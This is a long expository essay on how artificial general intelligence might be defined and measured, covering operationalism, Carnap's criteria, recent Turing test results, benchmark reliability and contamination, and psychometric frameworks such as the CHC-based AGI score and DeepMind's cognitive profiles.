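They are right that the comparison with a Turing machine proves too little. Given unlimited memory and time, a laptop could also compute anything computable, and so could many machines that nobody would call intelligent. For most purposes, what matters is how much a system can learn in a realistic time. But their standard is too strict to be useful. Nearly all possible problems are like the shuffled weather maps, with no pattern to find, and being unable to solve them is not a blind spot in any ordinary sense. If that inability makes a person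 specialised, the word no longer distinguishes people from systems built for a single task, such as spam filters.

Hassabis's examples suggest a more moderate claim, that people can learn far more than evolution prepared them for, though not everything. Science and aircraft are the work of many people over centuries, aided by writing and instruments, so they are evidence about humanity as a whole more than about a single brain. Still, each engineer who worked on the 747 had learned skills that no hunter-gatherer needed.

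The two men disagreed much more about the word than about the machines. Fortune (2026) reported that both said at Davos in January 2026 that LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said the systems of the time were "nowhere near" it.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, and it would not need to have every skill at the start.

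Testing for learning has a clear advantage, because a machine cannot pass simply by having practised the right tasks. But SAI has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. "Any task people can do" is at least as long a list as "most economically valuable work", and a tester would have to choose which new skills to time. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined and say that others can settle it. The definition still depends on a comparison with people, since it requires a machine to surpass them at everything they do. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set, although Goldfeder and colleagues complain that researchers rely too much on the human level.

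### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further than LeCun. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities work against each other. Young children learn quickly because their minds are flexible, but that flexibility also makes them poor at long-term planning. Gopnik expects machines to face similar trade-offs.

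For more than a century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many attribute this to a common underlying ability, which they call the general factor, or *g*. Others, including Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, dispute this explanation. Lupyan argues that intelligence tests reflect what a culture values and teaches at a particular time. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which almost nobody could have done a few centuries ago, because humanity has accumulated more knowledge and changed what it teaches, not because they are more intelligent than their ancestors.

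The correlation between test scores is well established, but it does not settle whether intelligence is general, because it describes differences between people and not what happens inside any one mind. People who run fast also tend to jump far, but this does not mean that the body has a single organ for athletics. Gopnik's trade-offs show that no mind can be best at everything, but a mind made of many separate abilities could still handle a great variety of tasks. For example, if the brains of Lupyan's schoolchildren are much like those of their ancestors, the same kind of brain can learn either farming or calculus.

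The correlation also comes from tests on people, and the uneven abilities of AI systems are a reason to doubt that it holds for machines. Testers have to try a machine on many different kinds of task to find out how general it is.

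## Can a test define intelligence?

Testing a machine on many kinds of task produces a set of scores, but someone still has to say what the scores measure. One answer is that intelligence is what the tests test, as the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923. He meant this as a starting point until research allowed a fuller definition, but people have often quoted it as a final one.

### Operationalism

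Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, turned a similar idea into a general view of scientific concepts. He studied matter at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. All existing gauges broke down there, so he had to ask what a statement about pressure meant when nothing could measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

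Operationalism holds that a concept has no meaning beyond the procedure used to measure it, which goes further than giving a term an operational definition. Its merit is that it makes people say how they would check a claim. Bridgman thought that Einstein's theory of relativity would not have shocked physicists if they had asked earlier how anyone could tell that two distant events happened at the same time.

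Psychologists adopted the idea more eagerly than physicists. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured hunger by the time since a rat's last meal. Two laboratories that use this measure will agree on which rats are hungry. But a sick rat may have no appetite after a day without food, and if hunger *means* time since the last meal, that rat still counts as hungry. Tolman avoided this mistake because he never denied that hunger was also a feeling.

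The main fault of operationalism, the view that a measurement method defines a concept, is that no test can be wrong. The philosopher Donald Gillies observed that, on this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the method is valid. If intelligence meant a score on a certain exam, and someone stole the answers and passed them round, everyone who memorised them would become more intelligent.

Operationalism also implies that two procedures define two concepts. Bridgman accepted this even for length. He thought the distance to a goalpost, measured with a ruler, and the distance to a star, worked out by reasoning about light, were different concepts that shared a name. He allowed scientists to keep the one name, purely for convenience, if the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would produce endless concepts of length and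 temperature, when science aims to explain many facts with few concepts.

Under Bridgman's rule, every new AGI benchmark would define a new kind of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, who adapt psychologists' tests, could not disagree with Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system learns, because they would be talking about different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* comes close to this position when it calls these two approaches and DeepMind's grid "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. That may be right, but finding out requires comparing the results.

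### How thermometers improved

Chang's history of temperature suggests a better model. In the 18th century the English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to melt glass thermometers and vaporise the mercury inside. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a new scale on this, assuming that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. His zero was the heat at which objects glow red, which is above the boiling point of mercury, so the new scale did not overlap with the mercury scale.

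A strict operationalist would have said that Wedgwood had invented a new concept and needed to do nothing more. But other people wanted his readings in ordinary degrees. Wedgwood converted them to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which he could measure at temperatures between the two scales. By this conversion, his air furnace reached 21,877°F, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

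The chemist John Daniell did not need a perfect thermometer to tell that some of Wedgwood's results were wrong. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, but on Wedgwood's scale its melting point was several times higher than red heat. Heating silver from red heat to melting took too little extra fuel and air for such a large difference to be believable. Daniell relied on rough knowledge that everyone shared, such as that a steady fire keeps raising the temperature of whatever is on it.

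Measurements can also correct the intuitions they were first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with what they could feel. But a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, while a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes, and people now trust the thermometer over their skin. The concept of temperature and the instruments for measuring it improved together.

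Intelligence tests can improve in the same way thermometers did. People already know that someone who understands addition can still add when the numbers change. If a machine gets a perfect score on an arithmetic test and then fails when a tester changes the numbers, it is reasonable to conclude that the test was poor. A good test may also correct common opinion, as chess programs did by showing that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence. But tests of AI may not come to agree with one another as closely as different kinds of thermometer eventually did.

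### Carnap's four demands

Rough knowledge of intelligence can be enough to expose a bad test, but not to choose between two reasonable definitions. In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap addressed this problem by describing how to replace an "inexact, prescientific concept" with an exact one. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, quotes Carnap's four requirements in *A General Theory of Intelligence Topics*: the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple.

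One of Carnap's examples was the word "fish", which people once used for most animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. The new concept departed from ordinary use but was more fruitful, because cold-blooded animals with gills have far more in common with each other than with whales.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, used the four demands to compare definitions of AI and to argue for his own, that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A doctor in an emergency ward fits this definition well because she has to treat patients before all the results are back and gets better with experience. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete list of the best moves does not fit, because it has all the knowledge it needs and never adapts. The definition would exclude Block's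 look-up table for the same reason.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should count for a little more, because people consider it when they call animals or human experts intelligent. This argument appeals to Carnap's demand for similarity. It seems fair, since few people would call a crow intelligent if it kept changing its methods but never got any food.

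The four demands often conflict. "A score of at least 90% on this benchmark" is an exact and simple definition of AGI, but it is unlike anything that people meant by the term. "A machine that can do whatever a person can do" is close to ordinary use but far from exact. It takes research to tell how fruitful either definition is. The benchmark definition, for example, is fruitful only if machines that reach 90% are also alike in other ways that matter. Joseph Chen (2026), of the University of Tokyo, applies Carnap's demands to six definitions of intelligence, including IQ testing and learning efficiency, and argues that existing definitions are too centred on humans to allow a fair comparison with machines.

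### What Turing proposed

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) made the best-known attempt to replace a vague question about machines with a procedure. The question was "Can machines think?" He reasoned that if the meaning of "think" depended on how people normally used the word, an opinion poll could settle the question. He considered this absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a game.

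In the original game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which from their typed answers. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that later became standard, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

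Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike a human that it would fail the test, so he did not claim that passing was necessary for intelligence.

### The 2025 result

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, first ran a simpler test in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reported that GPT-4, given the instructions that worked best, passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported pass rates of 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

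Jones and Bergen used the harder, three-party version of the test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

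The LLMs received one of two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave some background such as recent news. The persona version also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen compared the models with ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later added a 15-minute version with 205 people, in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. The full results are in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

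| System | Instructions | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | Not tested |

If the judges could not tell a machine from a person, they would be guessing, and the machine would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher, so the judges chose it over the real person more often than not. ELIZA's low scores show that the judges were not choosing at random.

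### Why few people took the pass as proof of AGI

The judges mostly did not test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style. Some of the most accurate judges picked a partner as human because it didn't know something any AI would know. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

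The scores support this interpretation. Judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although only GPT-4o could write programs and explain chemistry. GPT-4.5's score doubled when its instructions included a persona, which did not make it any better at reasoning. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instruction, and that a model cannot win by superficial tricks alone when it competes against a real person. This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't show that the test measures intelligence.

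The result also depended on the judges. With the same persona, Llama 3.1 convinced 65% of the Prolific judges but only 45% of the students, who may have been able to ask their partners about campus life. None of the judges were recruited as experts. Even Eddy Keming Chen and his three co-authors, who argue that AGI has arrived, treat the test as weak evidence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they put it in the lowest of three tiers, below olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving.

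### Moving the goalposts

Sceptics are often accused of moving the goalposts by discounting each test once a machine passes it. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel on which one person said that AGI might never happen and another said that it already had. The magazine expects people to keep citing mistakes as proof that machines are not really intelligent. The accusation is sometimes justified, because a sceptic who accepts any mistake as proof could not be persuaded by any result.

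The main objections to the Turing test, however, are much older than the pass. Critics had long warned that people too readily see a mind in a simple program, a tendency named after ELIZA, and Block published his objection to judging intelligence by conversation in 1981. Because these objections came before the result and the way the machine passed confirmed them, it is easier to defend changing the standard as a correction, like Daniell's rejection of Wedgwood's melting point for silver.

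Still, opinions about what is hard have changed too. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, and in 1950 a machine that answered well would have been astonishing. People now expect machines to be good at these things, so they look for humanity in jokes and typing errors. Anyone who would once have accepted good answers to Turing's questions as proof of intelligence, but now rejects them only because machines can give them, has unfairly changed the standard.

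The coffee test, which people usually credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, avoids the problem of gullible judges. A robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, finding the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug and working out how to use them. The test is hard to bluff, and most adults could pass it. But, like Gary Marcus's cooking test, it rules out any system without a body. A company could also train a robot on thousands of kitchens without teaching it to do anything else, so passing even a good single-task test is little evidence of generality.

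### Why a high score can mislead

A machine may have trained on the test questions or on very similar ones. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of problems that take professional mathematicians hours to solve. OpenAI's model o3 solved more than a quarter of them, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data while it was building the model. This does not prove that o3 had seen the answers, but no one could tell from the score alone how much of it was due to mathematical ability.

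Developers can also optimise for a test without seeing its questions. Once a benchmark becomes famous, companies have a reason to train on similar tasks, just as a school may teach exam technique at the expense of the subject. Some systems can also use large amounts of computing power to generate many possible answers and keep the one that fits best. This works on certain puzzles, including those of ARC-AGI, but helps little in deciding which problem to work on. Both methods raise the score but may not improve the ability the test was meant to measure.

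Other tests measure the wrong thing from the start. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955, which makes sense only if the ability is something more than the score. A mathematics exam made up of long word problems, for example, partly tests reading. If a pupil's mark rises sharply when a teacher reads the questions aloud, the original mark was not a valid measure of the pupil's mathematical ability.

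No single statistic establishes construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists look at whether the questions cover the whole ability, whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability, whether anything irrelevant affects the scores, and whether the scores predict how people do outside the test. The Turing test does badly as a measure of intelligence on at least two of these counts, since judges rarely asked about reasoning and a different persona produced very different scores.

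Because AI systems have uneven abilities, a test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. The bar exam, for example, does not need to check that human candidates know not to invent court cases, but in 2025 LLMs still routinely made up information when asked to write legal briefs. David Rein, a computer scientist at Model Evaluation and Threat Research, told Science News that year that passing such an exam does little to guarantee expert work in messy real conditions.

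### Humanity's First Exam

Even a valid test can mislead if it reports only how often a system succeeds on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 LLMs could answer easy questions reliably. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variations. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

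For one question, the chance that four tries are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c is the number of correct answers in the six runs and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. Suppose a model gives five correct answers out of six. Its ordinary score on that question is 83%, but the formula gives 5/15, or 33%. To get the score for the family, Kelly and colleagues multiplied the results for its four questions. One unreliable answer can therefore ruin an otherwise perfect family.

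The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Small differences also became much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

The lower scores can come from questions that a model fails every time, as well as from answers that vary between tries. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right every time, so nearly all its failures were on questions that it kept getting wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that they failed every time and half from inconsistency. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question,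 for example by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle, as one would expect from training on similar questions.

The results do not show that people are more reliable, because Kelly and colleagues did not give people the variations or ask them to repeat a question. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If their mistakes fell at random, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the questions were far from typical. They kept 432 of the 544 questions private so that developers could not train on them.

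People were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, while models showed the opposite pattern. Ranking questions by how hard people find them therefore produces a misleading scale for machines. A single average score can also hide a weakness that would soon be obvious at work.

### A checklist for tests of AGI

A test score is a useful measurement if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

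- Do the testers say which model and harness they tested, and which people they compared it with?
- Can they rule out that the developer trained the model on the questions or close copies of them?
- Does the result hold when they repeat the questions and change the details?
- Does the score agree with other tests of the same ability?
- Does it predict how well the system does at tasks outside the test?

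A definition of AGI must say how broad and how strong a machine's abilities need to be. It cannot simply name a test, because people need to be able to reject a test that turns out to measure something else. It should be close enough to ordinary use that people recognise what it defines, and exact enough that two people who accept it will usually classify the same machine the same way.

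## Can psychological tests made for people define AGI?

Psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests of mental ability and studying what the scores mean for people. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues adapted those tests to give machines an "AGI score", where 100% represents the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind followed in March 2026 with a framework that compares machines with a sample of real people and gives no overall score. Both approaches can show which human abilities a machine lacks, but it is much less certain that a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

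### How psychologists arrived at the list of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Almost all major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it to some degree. The theory came out of factor analysis, a statistical method for inferring hidden abilities from people's test scores.

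For example, suppose 500 people take four tests: defining words, answering general-knowledge questions, recognising rotated shapes, and imagining how a flat piece of card folds into a cube. People who are good at defining words tend to know more facts, and people who are good at recognising rotated shapes tend to be good at imagining the folds. Scores on the first two tests are less closely linked to scores on the last two. Two hidden abilities, or "factors", would explain this pattern, and a psychologist might call them verbal knowledge and spatial ability.

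In the simplest version of the method, each score is

x = aF + e

Here x is a person's score on a test, F is their level of the hidden ability, a is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and e is everything else, including luck. If two tests depend on the same ability, and their values of a are 0.8 and 0.7 on a standard scale, their scores will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Researchers can see only the correlations, so they work backwards to find the values of a that fit best. The calculation groups the tests, but people decide how many factors to keep and what to name them.

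Researchers combined many such studies into a three-level hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as visually scanning a complicated scene, are at the bottom. Broad abilities such as memory and reasoning are in the middle, and the general factor, *g*, is at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the middle level and made each worth 10 points out of 100. They chose a theory of human abilities because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body.

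### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule for sorting some cards from feedback | 0% | 70% |
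| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and answer questions without inventing facts | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 60% |
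| Speed | Quickly multiply 9 × 10 × 11 | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is divided into parts that are scored separately. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding a rule from examples), 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adapting to feedback.

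Hendrycks and colleagues don't set a fixed exam. They describe the tasks, give examples and sometimes name an existing set of questions, and anyone can judge whether a system can do the tasks. They usually treat a good result on a named set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. A score of 100% is also harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. They say it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which many people with a university degree have not.

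The paper gives GPT-5's total as 58% in some places and 57% in others. The difference comes from working memory, where the summary lists 5 points but the parts add up to 4. The table above uses the parts, and Hendrycks and colleagues also give 57% on their website.

In August 2026 the website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official score for any model released that year. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence of how far the best current systems are from 100%.

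### What an average hides

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 570, so their average, or arithmetic mean, is 57%. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. Using the lowest score as the summary would also give zero. Anyone summarising GPT-5's results in a single number has to decide how far a strength can make up for a weakness.

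Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for too much. Someone who forgets every conversation overnight would struggle as a personal assistant, however good they were at calculus. Fourati therefore uses the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable setting, p, that controls how much a low score counts:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

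Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores on n abilities. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean when p is −1, and the lowest score in the limit as p approaches −∞. A system with scores of 100% and 25% on two abilities would get 62.5%, 50%, 40% and 25% on these four measures. A system with equal scores would get the same result on all four.

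Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of M<sub>p</sub> over every value of p from −1 to 1:

½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> M<sub>p</sub> dp

This gives scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number so the formula would still work, and used the version of GPT-5's results that adds up to 58%. Neither choice matters much, since GPT-5's score would be about 23% with the corrected working-memory score and about 22% with a true zero for memory storage.

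If GPT-5 had scored 30% for long-term memory storage and its other scores had stayed the same, its arithmetic mean would have risen by only three points, to 60%, but its coherence score would have more than doubled, to about 54%. Fourati considers this an advantage, because fixing the weakest ability should help the whole system most. But it also makes the result depend heavily on how graders treat one disputed ability.

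Fourati supports the new measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version of the model. This is weak support because a puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and there is no reason it should match a percentage of human abilities.

The stricter averages can also give people misleadingly low scores. A blind professor with full marks for everything that does not require sight would score zero for visual processing, so her arithmetic mean would be below 90% and her geometric mean would be zero. Nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Fourati is right that some weaknesses can cripple a system, but which ones do so depends on what it has to do and what help it has. A formula that treats all ten abilities alike cannot be used to identify those weaknesses.

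Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, do without a total altogether. They also chose ten abilities, which they call faculties, but drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on intelligence tests. Eight of the faculties are basic:

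- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed in their AGI score, so a company could raise a model's score slightly by running it on faster chips.

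The evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others very hard. Their format should also vary, because a system may do well at multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answers.

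In the second stage, a large group of people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This is a lower standard than mastery of everything a well-educated adult might know, and easier to check because the testers can look at these adults' scores. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure AGI for lacking good comparisons with people.

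Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed on each faculty. These ten percentages form its cognitive profile, which might show it ahead of 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at social cognition. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

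This method has not yet produced results. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of imaginary systems, and said that good tests did not yet exist for several of the faculties.

### The Kaggle contest

To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants could submit tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition between 17 March and 16 April 2026.

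The blogger zxsimon and a partner made Turn Bench, the entry that won the prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon's post about it, describes simple games that last about 20 turns. In one set, a player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to give up the original plan.

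In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake" but kept building. In the other set of games, players must discover which creatures are strong against which opponents. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn, then spent the next ten or so turns checking creatures it had already seen lose. By the time it acted on what it had learned, the rules had changed.

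In these examples, testing a single faculty revealed a weakness that a general-knowledge test would have missed. Both models could presumably have explained the sunk cost fallacy, but they lost the game because they committed it themselves.

However, only five people tried Turn Bench, and they found it easy. Burnell and colleagues ask for a much larger, representative sample. zxsimon also acknowledges that the test does not closely resemble real work and has not been shown to give stable results when the instructions change. Winning the prize made Turn Bench a promising test but did not establish how the models compare with people in general.

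### How many people would pass?

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties could match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten.

If the ten abilities were independent, the chance of being above the median on all of them would be the same as getting heads on ten coin tosses in a row. That is (½)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, about 0.1% of people.

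In reality, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each of a person's scores can then be thought of as the sum of two equally important parts, one shared by all ten faculties and one specific to that faculty. The person is above the median on everything only if the shared part is large enough to outweigh the worst of the ten specific parts. The chance of this is the same as the chance that a particular one of eleven numbers drawn from the same bell curve is the largest, which is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

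The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 because nobody has measured the correlations between these ten faculties. Any realistic figure would still leave most people below the median on at least one faculty. Half of people could pass only if the ten scores were perfectly correlated.

By the same reasoning, a machine exactly at the median on all ten faculties would do better than about 9% of people on every faculty and worse than about another 9% on every faculty. The remaining 82% or so would be better than the machine at some faculties and worse at others. It is very unusual for a person to be average at everything, as this machine would be.

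This makes "human-level" ambiguous even after testers have fixed the reference group and the tasks. It can mean being at least average at everything, or being about as capable overall as a typical person, who has weak points. The first standard may be sensible for machines, because an employer can plan around a colleague's known weaknesses more easily than around a machine's unfamiliar ones. But a machine that fails it is not necessarily less general than most people, since most people would fail it too.

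### How much do the weights and the graders matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other choices would be reasonable. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Gary Marcus, one of the paper's authors, calls some of the decisions behind the score, including the weights, "fairly arbitrary". He still signed the paper because he supports its goal of explaining more clearly what it means to have a mind as flexible and general as a person's. He calls its breakdown of cognition "a good opening bid" and expects other researchers to divide the subject differently.

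The choice of weights greatly affects GPT-5's total. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If the three memory abilities counted for 20% each instead, it would score 44%. The weights within each ability are also debatable. For example, transcribing speech is worth 4 points, twice as much as planning and adapting to feedback combined.

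But the weights don't affect which machines count as AGI. A system with full marks on every ability scores 100% under any set of weights, and also under Fourati's formula, while a system that falls short on any ability scores less. The arbitrary choices therefore affect only claims about progress, such as the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. Going from 57% to 67% need not be as hard or as important as going from 90% to 100%.

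The graders' judgement is a more serious problem because it can also affect the definition. Someone has to decide, for example, how often a model may invent a fact before it loses the 4 points for accuracy. GPT-5 got none of those points, even though it answers many factual questions correctly. If another grader gave GPT-5 one more point on each of the eight abilities where it fell short, its total would rise from 57% to 65%. Near the top of the scale, two graders could disagree about whether a machine had reached 100%.

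Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their descriptions and examples are clear enough for people to do the grading themselves. Different graders may publish different scores, and readers can decide whose judgement is reasonable. They also argue that an open list of tasks will last longer than a fixed set of questions, because graders can switch to better tests and developers cannot simply train on the answers. They suggest rewording the questions to catch a model that has memorised a test.

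This is a good reason not to tie the definition to a single exam, but without one, the score is less precise than it seems. Burnell and colleagues handle the problem better in principle by requiring independent checks and a measure of uncertainty for each result. Several trained graders could also score the same system separately, as examiners often do with essays, and report how much they disagreed.

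### Do external memory and search count?

The zero for long-term memory storage may depend on what counts as part of the system. An LLM can work with the text in its context window, the material it can take into account at one time. A harness can also save notes in a file and put them back into the window the next day. A user who asks for yesterday's shopping list may then get the right answer, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

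Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They object mainly that rereading a large amount of text is slow and takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and works badly for tasks that build up over days or weeks. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a component that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience.

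Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument about web search. A model that looks up the date of a battle may give the right answer even though its own recall is unreliable. Search also can't replace a memory of private experience, since no website records what a particular customer said last week. A system could store its past conversations and search those, but they doubt that looking up a conversation would amount to learning from it.

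People use workarounds too. A doctor writes notes after each appointment because she will not remember every patient, and her patients judge her by the treatment they get. It is also hard to say which methods are workarounds. Many LLMs solve difficult problems by writing out the steps first, using their strength in language to make up for weaker reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that can do this, but did not treat the method as a contortion.

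Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, however it works inside. By their standard, a system that reliably remembers a customer's preferences for a year has a good memory, whether the information is in the model or in a file. They accept that including tools can spoil a particular test. For example, a question about medieval history no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet for the answer. At a minimum, they require that people taking the test have the same tools as the machine.

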